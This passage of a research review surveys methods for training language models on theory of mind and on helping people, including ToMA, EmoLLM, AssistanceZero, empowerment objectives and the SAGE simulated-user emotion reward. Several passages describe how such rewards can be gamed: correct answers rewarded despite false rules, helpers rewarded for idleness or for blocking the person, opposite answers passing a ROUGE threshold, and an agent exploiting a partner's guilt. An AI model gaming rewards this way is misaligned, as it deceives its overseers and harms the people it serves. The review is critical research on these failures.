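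Liu and colleagues report better results than existing methods on six alignment tests, but these cover social norms, morality and truthfulness, not distress. The recorded ratings are also fixed, so if training leads the model to write a new kind of answer, no neighbour can react to it. The model can also learn which answers earn high ratings without inferring what the neighbours believe or want.

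### Writing a rule before the answer

*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, by Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, starts from the gap in SimpleToM. They hypothesize that models can make the separate inferences but fail to connect them, so they train a model to write one if-then sentence before it answers. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. A suitable rule would be that if Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk, she will use it to make the latte. For Anna, the rule might be that if she keeps returning to the meeting and asks for nothing, she will take a list of tips as a sign that nobody listened.

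The reward again adds a layout score (0.5 if valid, -0.5 if not) to an answer score (2 if correct, -2 if not). A valid layout has one field for the answer and one for the rule, and the rule must contain the word "if" followed by some text. A correct answer after a correctly formatted rule thus earns 2.5, even if the rule is false or unrelated to the question.

Oh and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama 3 models. They first gave the models a short round of supervised fine-tuning, using up to 100 examples per dataset with rules written by GPT-5-mini, and then trained them by GRPO with eight responses to each question. The four datasets were Hi-ToM, ToMi, a set of location questions from OpenToM, and BigToM, whose stories resemble Noor's and come with questions about what people believe and what they will do. The table gives accuracy in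 per cent, averaged over the five Qwen2.5 models.

| Method | Hi-ToM | ToMi | BigToM | OpenToM | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answer only | 19.5 | 47.8 | 62.8 | 52.0 | 45.5 |
| Untrained, rule first | 27.8 | 49.8 | 73.9 | 58.2 | 52.4 |
| Supervised, answer only | 32.0 | 74.0 | 82.5 | 78.1 | 66.7 |
| Supervised, rule first | 31.3 | 60.6 | 84.0 | 69.6 | 61.4 |
| GRPO, free reasoning | 35.3 | 71.4 | 87.2 | 74.1 | 67.0 |
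| GRPO, rule first | 47.0 | 82.6 | 91.2 | 76.3 | 74.2 |

The models were less accurate when they learned to imitate GPT-5-mini's rules than when they learned to imitate answers alone, so learning to write a plausible rule is evidently different from learning to use one. With GRPO, models that wrote rules scored 7.2 points higher than models that reasoned freely. The Llama models mostly showed the same advantage.

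The result is weaker evidence about the gap between belief and action than the average suggests. The gains over free reasoning were 11 to 12 points on Hi-ToM and ToMi, both of which Zhong and colleagues flagged for shortcuts. BigToM is the only dataset that Oh and colleagues chose partly to test the step from belief to action, and the gain there was 4 points, most of it from the smallest model. The 7-billion-parameter model improved only from 92.8% to 93.1%.

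The comparison was also uneven, because only the rule-writing models had a preliminary round of fine-tuning. When Oh and colleagues dropped that round, the rule-writing models' lead shrank to 0.84 points. Most of the lead therefore seems to depend on the fine-tuning, which used a few hundred examples from a stronger model. Brevity doesn't explain the lead, because asking the 7-billion-parameter model to keep its free reasoning to about a sentence raised its Hi-ToM score only from 44.4% to 46.1%, compared with 60.0% when it wrote rules.

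Oh and colleagues then inserted the trained models' rules into the stories and gave them to GPT-4o-mini. Rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters raised its accuracy, except for the 3-billion-parameter model's rules on Hi-ToM. Rules from smaller models lowered it. In one ToMi story, Noah leaves the patio before Hannah moves a sweater out of a bucket, and the question is where Noah will look for it. The smallest model's rule was that if Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket. That model still answered correctly, though it's hard to see how the rule could have helped. The 3-billion-parameter model's rule ended with the answer, that Noah will look in the bucket, so the rules, like Lu and colleagues' traces, may have raised accuracy partly by passing on answers.

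### Planning a reply around what an event means

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmoLLM*, apply a similar idea to replies. They draw on appraisal theory, a view in psychology on which an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event in light of her goals and her ability to cope. Losing a job may be a relief to someone who was about to resign. Their model writes down the facts of the situation ($F$), the person's needs ($N$), what the facts mean for those needs ($A$), the resulting emotion ($E$) and a strategy for the reply ($S$). Each step depends on earlier ones:

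$$(F, N) \to A, \qquad A \to E, \qquad (F, N, A, E) \to S$$

In Anna's case, the facts are that she lost her job and keeps thinking about the meeting. She needs to make sense of it. She is probably ashamed, because she blames herself for something she can no longer change. A sensible strategy is to ask about the meeting and leave job hunting for later.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from ESConv's 1,300 conversations, with added notes on needs, appraisals and emotions, and then imitates plans and replies written by GPT-5-mini. In the second, it practises by reinforcement learning in conversations of up to eight turns with a simulated user, which is also GPT-5-mini. At each turn it writes four candidate replies. It then takes the user's role and predicts how a reply would change the user's needs, appraisal and emotion, looking up to three steps ahead. GPT-5-mini, now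 acting as judge, supplies the scores for

$$r_t = \lambda_1 R_{\text{reliability}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{plan}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{prediction}} - \lambda_4 R_{\text{overthinking}}$$

where the weights $\lambda$ are constants and the last term penalises long planning for simple messages. The total for a conversation adds up these scores and includes a further reward for improvement in the user's predicted emotional state.

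Zhang and colleagues illustrate the prediction score with a case much like Ben's draft. A user has a deadline tomorrow, has just received another request for changes, and feels like shutting down. The model plans to calm the user first and then suggest one small step, but its candidate reply tells the user to make a checklist and finish one section at a time. The model predicts that this reply will leave the user anxious and under more pressure. The judge considers both whether the prediction is plausible and whether the predicted effect fits the chosen strategy. This prediction is plausible, but added pressure doesn't fit a plan to calm the user, so it scores lower than it would on plausibility alone. The score therefore favors replies that carry out the model's plan.

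Zhang and colleagues tested a trained version of Qwen3-8B on 400 new scenarios, 100 each from everyday emotional conversations, technical support, medical questions and academic peer review. In the emotional conversations, training raised the share resolved satisfactorily from 88.7% to 92.1%, and the judge's rating of how empathic and fitting the replies were from 3.84 to 4.92 out of 5. Supervised fine-tuning on replies alone raised the rating to 4.07 but lowered the share resolved to 87.3%. Prompting the untrained model to write the five-step plan raised the share resolved to 91.0% and the rating to 4.10. Prompting alone therefore produced most of the gain in resolved conversations but only about a quarter of the gain in the rating.

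They also retrained the model with parts of the method missing. The figures below are again for the emotional conversations.

| Version | Resolved (%) | Empathy rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 92.1 | 4.92 |
| Without the plan | 86.4 | 4.57 |
| Without the first stage | 90.2 | 4.79 |
| Without the prediction reward | 87.2 | 4.67 |

The plan mattered most, but Zhang and colleagues removed all five steps at once, so their results can't show whether the appraisal adds anything to naming the emotion, or whether a line stating the strategy would work just as well. The first stage alone lowered factual accuracy in the medical conversations from 87.5% to 76.1%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded reliability then raised it to 91.9%.

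These scores come from language models, and the tests used the same simulator as the training. In a small internal check, people who didn't know which model was which ranked 100 sets of three conversations. The trained model's average rank was between 1.43 and 1.48, depending on the source, while the untrained model's was about 2.5.

### Choosing inferences by how the conversation turns out

In its first stage, EmoLLM learns its inferences from a stronger model. In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead have the model generate its own guesses and keep the useful ones. Their method, ToMA, uses scenarios from SOTOPIA, an environment in which two agents with their own goals talk to each other. In one scenario, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket.

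The model reads the opening of a conversation and writes two hypotheses about the speakers' mental states. For Anna, one might be that she blames herself and the other that she is worried about money. The model then writes two possible messages for each hypothesis. A simulation continues the conversation from each of the four messages for up to four turns, with another model, Qwen2.5-14B, as the partner. Gemini Flash scores how fully each speaker achieved their goal, from 0 to 10. Hwang and colleagues keep every pair of hypothesis and message that averages at least 9 across the two speakers, or the best pair if none does. They then fine-tune the model to write the hypothesis from the conversation, and the message from the conversation and the hypothesis.

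This is supervised fine-tuning again, but the model imitates its own most successful attempts. The selection favours useful hypotheses, whether or not they are true, so a mistaken guess about Anna stays in the training data if it leads to a good conversation. Hwang and colleagues accept this because mental states can have several valid readings, and they don't try to find a single correct one. After training, the model's hypotheses were more often about intentions and less often about emotions. That suits a negotiation over a blanket, but might make the model worse at consoling someone.

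### Whether the inference causes the better reply

ToMA also provides the clearest test of whether writing the inference improves the reply, because Hwang and colleagues trained one version on the selected messages without the hypotheses. The table gives results on 14 difficult scenarios. GPT-5-mini scored goal achievement from 0 to 10 and the effect on the speakers' relationship from -5 to 5.

| Version | Goal, Qwen2.5-3B | Goal, Qwen2.5-7B | Goal, Llama 3.1 8B | Relationship, Qwen2.5-3B | Relationship, Qwen2.5-7B | Relationship, Llama 3.1 8B |
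|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 | 0.18 | 0.58 | -1.59 |
| Untrained, told to write hypotheses | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 | 1.04 | 2.17 | -0.52 |
| Trained on messages only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 | 1.22 | 1.36 | -0.35 |
| Trained on hypotheses only | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.33 |
| Trained on both (ToMA) | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 | 1.90 | 2.33 | 1.27 |

Training on the hypotheses as well as the messages raised goal scores by 0.6 to 0.8 points and relationship scores by 0.7 to 1.6, compared with training on messages alone. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, telling the untrained version to write hypotheses worked better than training it only on messages from conversations that went well. The message-only version also did less to protect the relationship.

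But in those conversations both speakers were copies of the same model, so each also had a better partner. ToMA was also tested with untrained partners, which is closer to a person talking with a chatbot. There, its advantage over the untrained model that wrote hypotheses was smaller and less consistent. With the smallest partner, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.39 on its own goal, compared with 3.84 for the untrained model. With a partner of its own size, the scores were 4.34 and 4.35.

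Removing the hypotheses also removes text, and a model may do better with more text to work through, whatever that text contains. The same problem affects EmoLLM's version without a plan, and Wang and colleagues' comparison of RLVER models trained with and without a reasoning trace. Some other results are even weaker evidence. Lv and colleagues' ranking shows that models' skill at inference and skill at replying vary separately. Wu and colleagues' reward for sound reasoning improved both interpretations and answers, but that doesn't show that one improvement caused the other.

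To find out whether the plan's content matters, researchers would have to change only that content, for example by replacing the plan for Anna with an equally long and plausible one in which she wants practical help. If the model then sends job tips, it is using the plan, but if it still asks about the meeting, the plan has little effect on the reply. None of these studies ran this test on a trained model's own replies.

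The closest results come from experiments in which researchers added text to a model's prompt. Gu and colleagues' reminders improved predictions of behaviour, and the nonsensical rules from small models made GPT-4o-mini less accurate. Both results suggest that the content of an inference influences a model when the inference is in its prompt. A model may rely less on the inferences it writes itself. For example, the smallest Qwen model wrote that Noah would enter the bucket, then correctly answered where he would look.

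## Rewarding help with another agent's goal

Researchers can reward a model when the person it is helping gets what they want, rather than asking the model to name the goal. Wrong guesses then reduce the reward, because they lead to wrong help. Most of this work uses simulated homes, building games and code editors, where a program can check whether the person reached the goal.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

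People rarely announce their goals, but their actions give evidence of them. Suppose Ben knows that Anna is either claiming unemployment benefit or applying for a new job, and thinks the two equally likely. Then he sees her dig out her old employment contract. She would do this with probability 0.6 if she were claiming benefit and 0.2 if she were applying for a job. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal $g$ after an act $a$:

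$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

For the benefit claim, this is 0.6 × 0.5 divided by (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 0.75.

Whether Ben should now start filling in the benefit form depends on how much harm the wrong help would do. Say the right help is worth 4, the wrong help is worth -4, and asking Anna first subtracts 1. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 4 - 0.25 × 4 = 2, while asking and then helping correctly is worth 4 - 1 = 3, so he should ask. Suppose Anna does a second thing that is also three times as likely when she is claiming the benefit as when she is not. The probability that she is claiming it rises to 0.9, and acting at once is worth 3.2, so he should help without asking. If the wrong help were worth 0 instead of -4, acting after the first clue would also be worth 3, and asking would have no advantage.

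The difficulty lies in finding numbers like 0.6 and 0.2. The usual approach, called inverse planning, assumes that people choose actions that suit their goals and beliefs, and reasons backwards from the actions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, have a language model propose the possible goals and beliefs and estimate each probability. Their method starts with a simple account $M$ of the person's mind and adds a mental variable, such as a belief, if that raises

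$$U(M, q) = -H(P(q \mid X)) - \alpha |M|$$

where $q$ is the thing to infer, $X$ is the observed behaviour, $H$ is the remaining uncertainty, $|M|$ is the number of mental variables and $\alpha$ is the cost of each. Adding Anna's beliefs could matter, because she might have dug out the contract in the mistaken belief that a new employer would want to see it. But the formula rewards certainty, not accuracy, so bad estimates from the language model could make the method confident of the wrong goal.

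### Reaching the goal, and reaching it sooner

The simplest reward for helping is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the person reaches the goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This reward teaches the helper to avoid getting in the way, but not necessarily to help. If Anna would have claimed her benefit without Ben, he earns the full reward even if he does nothing.

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) is an early test that shows this problem clearly. The helper watches a simulated resident do a household chore once, then joins her in a different apartment, where she has the same goal. Each goal lists two to eight kinds of requirement, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. There are 1,011 training tasks and two sets of 100 test tasks, and an attempt fails if the goal isn't met within 250 steps. On the harder test set, which mixes two chores, the resident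 succeeded alone 95.4% of the time, so a helper that stood still would have earned almost the maximum reward.

A reward for speed removes that free credit. Puig and colleagues measure

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{L_{\text{alone}}}{L_{\text{together}}} - 1$$

where $L$ is the number of steps the task takes. Cutting a task from 100 steps to 80 gives a speedup of 0.25, and doing nothing gives zero. On the harder test set, their best helper achieved a speedup of 0.21, but the success rate fell from 95.4% to 88.6%. A reward for speed alone would count that as good help.

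They therefore also used a combined score of $1 - 0.004T$ for a success after $T$ steps and -1 for a failure. Cutting a successful task from 100 steps to 83 raises this score by about 0.07, while turning a success at 100 steps into a failure lowers it by 1.6, about 23 times as much.

Poor inference explains much of the trouble. On single chores, 85% of the requirements the helper inferred were correct, and it found 96% of the requirements in the resident's goal. On mixed chores, these figures fell to 68% and 64%. A capable helper with the wrong goal might do more damage than a less capable one. When Puig and colleagues gave such a helper random goals, it kept undoing the resident's work, and the two came into conflict in 40% of attempts.

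In 90 trials, 12 participants took the simulated resident's place. They succeeded more often with the random-goal helper than the simulated resident did, because they noticed the conflict and finished other parts of the chore first, while the simulated resident kept competing over the same objects. The simulation therefore overestimated the harm from this helper, though it ranked the three helpers in the same order as the trials with people.

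Reinforcement learning contributed little to these results. The best helpers planned their actions by search, and one that learned all its behaviour by reinforcement learning did no better than one acting at random. The reinforcement-learned helper usually picked up the right object but failed to put it in the right place. All the helpers had to settle on a goal before they started helping. *NOPA* (2023) introduced an online version of the challenge, in which the helper infers the goal while it helps, so that it can learn from what the resident does next.

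A speed reward also requires knowing how long the person would have taken alone. A simulator can run the same task with and without help, but Anna's job loss can't be repeated to make that comparison. Finishing faster isn't always better for the person, either. If Anna is learning to write applications, finishing them for her would earn a high reward but leave her no better at writing them.

### Sharing a goal that only the person knows

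An assistance game gives the person and the helper the same reward but tells only the person what it depends on. Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea under other names. The two players jointly maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value and $R_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$, which depends on the situation, on what both players do and on the person's goal $\theta$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The helper can't see $\theta$. Since wrong help lowers the helper's own reward, the helper can profit from asking, as Ben did, or from waiting to see what the person does.

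Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in the block-building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$. The person sees the plan of a house, and the helper must work out from the person's building what the house should look like. At each step the reward is

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

where $d$ is the number of blocks that someone must still place or break to finish the house, $s$ is the situation before the step and $s'$ the situation after it. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, which would penalise correct blocks, but its description makes the intention clear.)

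PPO, the standard algorithm, failed at this. Most of an untrained helper's blocks are wrong, so early in training it mainly learns to avoid penalties by leaving the building to the person. The reward is also noisy, because it depends on the person's blocks as well as the helper's.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tried rewarding the helper only for the blocks it placed itself. The helper built slightly more, but they warn that this reward no longer matches the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the helper may gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it can place them instead.

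Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates inference from action. A neural network learns to predict which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. The helper then uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, much as AlphaZero searches through moves in board games. The table gives results with a simulated person building houses that the helper had not seen in training.

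| Helper | House completed (%) | Person's actions | Share built by helper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO, shared reward | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| PPO, own blocks only | 74.0 | 200 | 3.5 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |

AssistanceZero did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training, so the extra computation at test time doesn't explain its lead.

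The helper learns goals from the simulated person's behaviour, so the results depend heavily on how that person is simulated. Real participants building alone finished 80% of a house in ten minutes. A simulated person trained only to maximise reward finished 99%, and one that imitated recorded human play finished 41%. A combination of imitation and planning finished 75% and predicted people's actions fairly well, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it for the final helper. Its imitation component learned from only 18 recorded sessions with five people.

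The final AssistanceZero helper also did well with real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for a model that imitated such an expert. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero helper than when they worked alone. They particularly liked that it removed the remaining misplaced blocks after they broke one or two. Its lead over the imitating model is less impressive than it looks, because that model had only about nine sessions of expert help to learn from, after pretraining on simulated building.

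AssistanceZero isn't a language model, and Laidlaw and colleagues only outline how the method might apply to conversation. One language model would play a person with a task, and another, which knows the task, would judge whether the helper had completed it. The helper would earn nothing for fooling the simulated person unless it also fooled the judge. The reward wouldn't be based on how the simulated person says they feel, but it would still depend on a learned judge.

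### Leaving the person with more options

Empowerment rewards try to avoid goal inference altogether. They reward the helper for leaving a person with more influence over what happens next, whatever that person wants. Klyubin and colleagues (2005) defined empowerment as

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

where $A$ is the person's action or sequence of actions, $S'$ is the situation that results, and $I$ is the mutual information between them, meaning how much the action reveals about the result. The maximum covers all the ways the person could choose. If Anna has four buttons that reliably lead to four different results, her empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If two of them stop working and lead to the same result as a third, it falls to 1 bit.

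Finding the maximum is hard, so later methods often use effective empowerment, which measures the influence of the actions the person tends to choose. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) trained helpers to increase effective empowerment without a model of the person's reward. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types.

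Their method, Empower, rests on the observation that predictable text gives its writer little influence. Suppose Anna is writing to the benefits office and has typed "Dear Sir or". Almost anyone would continue with "Madam", so a helper can write that for her without taking away a choice. It should stop before the sentence that explains why she left her job. To find such stopping points, Empower takes text that someone has already written, picks a random position $n$, and finds the longest continuation that a language model considers likely enough:

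$$i^* = \max\{i : -\log \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta\}$$

where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text so far, $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability that the language model gives to the next $i$ tokens, and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta = 0.32$ and logarithms to base 2, the whole continuation must have a probability above about 80%. The helper then learns by supervised fine-tuning to write that continuation and stop. There is no reinforcement learning, and the "human" training text consisted of 4,138 programs written by another language model, Gemma-3-27B.

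Ellis and colleagues tested three helpers on 554 programming problems, with a language model playing the programmer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Helper | Simulated programmer | Untrained helper | Best supervised baseline | Empower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-3-27B | 6.4 | 7.0 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 9.2 | 10.1 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 8.6 | 10.1 | 17.0 |
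| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 17.0 | 11.2 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3 | 16.7 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 16.1 | 16.5 | 24.9 |

The supervised baselines learned to write continuations of a fixed or random length, so the gains suggest that choosing where to end a suggestion matters. These gains are smaller than the abstract's average improvement of 192% over a supervised baseline. With Gemma as the programmer, Empower led to 68% to 151% more solved problems than the best supervised helper. For Qwen3-8B with the Llama programmer, limiting the untrained helper to 10 tokens per suggestion gave a solve rate of 19.8%, within sampling error of Empower's result.

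More seriously, the tables compare helpers only with one another, not with the simulated programmer working alone, so they can't show that Empower leaves the programmer better off than having no helper. Puig and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues both compared their helpers with having no helper.

Eighteen people also tried an Empower helper and an untrained helper limited to 20 tokens. Fourteen said they would rather use Empower. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained helper's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with about 333 from the untrained helper, and its suggestions were roughly half as long, so people may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. The study reports preferences and edits, but not whether participants solved more of the problem. It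 also used a much looser threshold, $\eta = 4$, than the simulated tests.

Unpredictable choices aren't always important. The name of a variable is hard to predict, but changing it throughout a program doesn't change what the program does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that empowerment itself has the same weakness. If one screen offers Anna 1,024 fonts for her CV and another offers two buttons, one to claim her benefit and one to submit her job application, the fonts give her 10 bits of empowerment and the buttons give her 1. A helper that maximises empowerment would choose the fonts, even though she can't reach either of her possible goals with them.

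Empowerment also overlooks whether the buttons do what their labels promise. If someone swaps the wiring, Anna's choice still determines the result, so her empowerment stays at 1 bit, but she gets the wrong result each time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues contrast this with a measure from Heitzig and Potham (2026) that counts the goals a person could achieve:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(s, g)^{\zeta}$$

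$C_h(s, g)$ is the probability, optionally discounted for delay, that the person would reach goal $g$ if they tried, and $\zeta$ controls how strongly the measure favours reliable success. The working buttons score $\log_2 2 = 1$. The fonts and the swapped buttons score negative infinity, because Anna can't reach either goal. The measure fixes both failures, but it needs a list of goals she might have and a model of how she would pursue them, which empowerment was meant to avoid. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of their measures is a safe objective on its own.

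More options for one person can also mean fewer for someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't meet. They measure the loss to a bystander as

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{reference}}) - J_B(\pi_{\text{trained}})$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over time, first with a reference helper, such as one that acts at random, and then with the trained one. A positive value means that training the helper has left the bystander with less influence.

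They tested this in small grid worlds where a helper can move boxes that block people's paths. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the helper's objective and abilities. More capable helpers didn't always do more harm, and changing the objective altered the rate even with the same layout. The bystanders in these experiments followed fixed strategies, so they couldn't complain or change their approach as real people might. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes using principles from social choice theory to combine the power of everyone affected, instead of serving one user.

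### When the model has its own goal

In many conversations, the model has its own goal instead of acting as a helper. This is true in SOTOPIA, where Hwang and colleagues trained ToMA and each speaker has a goal. Suppose the model plays one of two campers with a single blanket, and its goal is to keep the blanket. If its reward is only its own goal score, noticing that its friend feels guilty about packing badly helps it earn more reward, while the friend spends the night cold. A reward for a speaker's own goal can therefore improve theory of mind without making the model more helpful, unless the reward also counts the friend's welfare.

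ToMA averages the two speakers' goal scores, which discourages a model from reaching its own goal by sacrificing its friend's. But one speaker's gain can still make up for the other's loss. When no message reaches the cut-off, scores of 10 and 2 (an average of 6) beat scores of 5 and 6 (an average of 5.5), so ToMA could keep the message that gets one camper the whole blanket. Because its simulations are short, ToMA also doesn't reward a generous message that helps only later.

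Models can fail to help even when they lose nothing by helping. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) cites an experiment by Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) in which capable models coordinated poorly under those conditions. It also cites Juneja and colleagues (2026), who found that leading models could report a partner's beliefs and still score 0% on hard tasks that required acting on those beliefs.

Ishfaq and Melo propose turning such failures into training material. They started with records of language-model agents working together on software and other tasks, in which earlier researchers had marked failures to coordinate. They kept a failure only if one agent had acted without considering a partner's identifiable role, belief, intention or knowledge, the record showed what would have worked better, and they could write a clear question and answer about it.

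In one case, a coding agent entered a time as HH:MM in a field that accepts only a whole hour from 0 to 23. A testing agent then checked the schedule without checking the format. The question is which format the coding agent treats as valid, and the model answer also includes that the tester should check the format first. This is closer to helping than a question about where Anna will look for a letter, because the answer includes what one agent should do given what another believes.

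Ishfaq and Melo set aside 258 records because the partner in them was only a program that ran code and had no beliefs to track. They examined 242 others in full. Only 39 of these yielded a usable question, and 36 of the 39 came from one software-writing system. In many of the rest, the agents had repeated themselves or hit a technical problem, and a mistaken view of a partner did not explain the failure. In a trial on 18 records, two people sorted 17 the same way.

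In training, the model's answer earns a reward of 1 if its ROUGE-L score against the official answer exceeds 0.2 out of 1, and 0 otherwise. ROUGE-L measures shared wording by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Ishfaq and Melo chose this low threshold because a stricter one gave almost no rewards to learn from. An answer can pass while saying the opposite of the official one, since "the coder treats this format as invalid" differs from "the coder treats this format as valid" by a single word.

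Ishfaq and Melo used these rewards to train Qwen2.5-1.5B by GRPO for 200 steps, but the learning rate was so low that the model barely changed. The trained and untrained models gave the same answers to 28 test questions and passed two. Ishfaq and Melo therefore don't claim that training had an effect. They also point out that the training questions were mostly about writing software while the test questions were about general tasks, so the results would have been hard to interpret even if the model had learned something. A successful rerun would show that a model can learn from these questions. To show that real failures make better training material, they would need to compare questions based on real failures with invented questions of equal difficulty.

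## Training on the emotion score of a simulated person in distress

A program cannot check whether Anna feels better the way it can check whether a house is finished. Some researchers therefore use a simulated user that plays someone like her and gives an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply. A team at the Chinese company Tencent built such a simulator, called SAGE, to test chatbots, and then used SAGE's scores as the reward in RLVER.

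### Building the simulated person

In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) create each simulated person from a random set of three character traits, three sentences the person might say to a friend, and an age. A language model expands these into a persona with a name, a job, habits, hobbies and a way of speaking. Wang and colleagues give the example of Li Jiajun, a 28-year-old singing teacher who loves the gym and is too impatient for the classics.

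The language model then writes a background on a theme such as how to break up with a partner. The background covers what happened and when, who is in conflict, and what the person has already tried. It also lists which kinds of reply will raise the person's mood and which will lower it, and the simulator follows this list when it judges a reply.

Each simulated person has a stated goal, which in these scenarios is a heart-to-heart talk, and a hidden intention that they may hint at but must not reveal. SAGE uses eight hidden intentions, and Wang and colleagues later spread their 500 training scenarios across the same eight.

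| Hidden intention | Training scenarios |
|---|---|
| To hear that they are not at fault | 66 |
| To be guided in reflecting on what happened | 66 |
| To have the underlying problems analysed critically | 66 |
| To receive deep empathy, not just comfort | 64 |
| To have someone listen attentively | 63 |
| To understand why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| To get advice that really helps | 58 |
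| To receive sincere praise for what they did | 57 |

After each reply, the simulator works through a fixed series of questions. What is the reply trying to say? Does it fit the person's goal and hidden intention? What is going through the person's mind, and how does the person feel about the reply? The simulator then chooses a change $\Delta_t$ between -10 and 10 and updates the emotion score:

$$e_t = e_{t-1} + \Delta_t$$

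A second round of reasoning produces the person's answer, using the new score and the thoughts from the first round. The person sounds negative if the score is below 40 and neutral if it is between 40 and 70. The person says thank you and goodbye if the score reaches 100, and a very low score also ends the conversation.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a simulated person with an emotion score of 40 says they have been going to a lot of events but feel that something is missing, and asks whether the chatbot has ever felt that way. GPT-4o gave a short, warm reply and asked which piece of the puzzle was missing, and the score rose to 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the feeling to a missing link in its own data, and the score fell to 30. The person said the analogy sounded impressive but asked whether the chatbot understood what it was like to come home to an empty house.

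### Checking the score

Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire psychologists use to measure the relationship between a counsellor and a client. It covers whether the counsellor understands the client, shows regard, is sincere, and stays well disposed whatever the client says. DeepSeek-V3, rather than a client, rated how well the simulated people's inner thoughts matched 12 statements from a short version of the questionnaire. In tests of ten chatbots, these ratings had a correlation of 0.818 with the final emotion scores, where 1 would be a perfect match.

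Zhang and colleagues describe the ratings as independent, but the model that rated the thoughts, DeepSeek-V3, also played the simulated people, writing their thoughts and choosing their scores. If it writes that Anna finally feels understood, it will probably raise her score and rate her as feeling understood. The correlation shows that the simulator is consistent with itself, but not that a real person would feel the same way.

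In a second check, DeepSeek-V3 rated the conversations for natural flow, attentiveness and depth of connection, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.788 with the emotion scores. This is only slightly better evidence, because the conversations include the simulated person's answers, which the simulator writes to suit the score. A rater could infer the score from how friendly those answers sounded.

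In a third check, four annotators looked at 100 points in conversations, with the same information as the simulator, and said whether the score should go up or down. Their answers matched the simulator's 85.3% of the time on average, while they agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. When they saw the simulator's thoughts and predicted change, they judged them reasonable in 89.5% of cases. This check is the best evidence for SAGE, but it covers only the direction of the change, and a reward also depends on its size. The annotators had also read the script for what would please the person, so their agreement shows only that the simulator follows the script, which may not be true to life.

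Zhang and colleagues also replaced DeepSeek-V3 with other models as the simulated person. The tested chatbots averaged 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3, 58.3 with Gemini 2.5, 63.9 with a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5, and 64.8 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave credit for surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 marked down generic comfort. The ranking of the chatbots changed less, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. (An appendix puts every pair above 0.91, which contradicts the paper's own table.) SAGE is therefore more useful for ranking chatbots than for measuring how good any of them is.

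### From test to training

Wang and colleagues turned this test into a training environment for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote 500 scenarios for training and tested the model on 100 others, which they call the Sentient Benchmark. They told the model that it was chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer, but they didn't show it the hidden intention.

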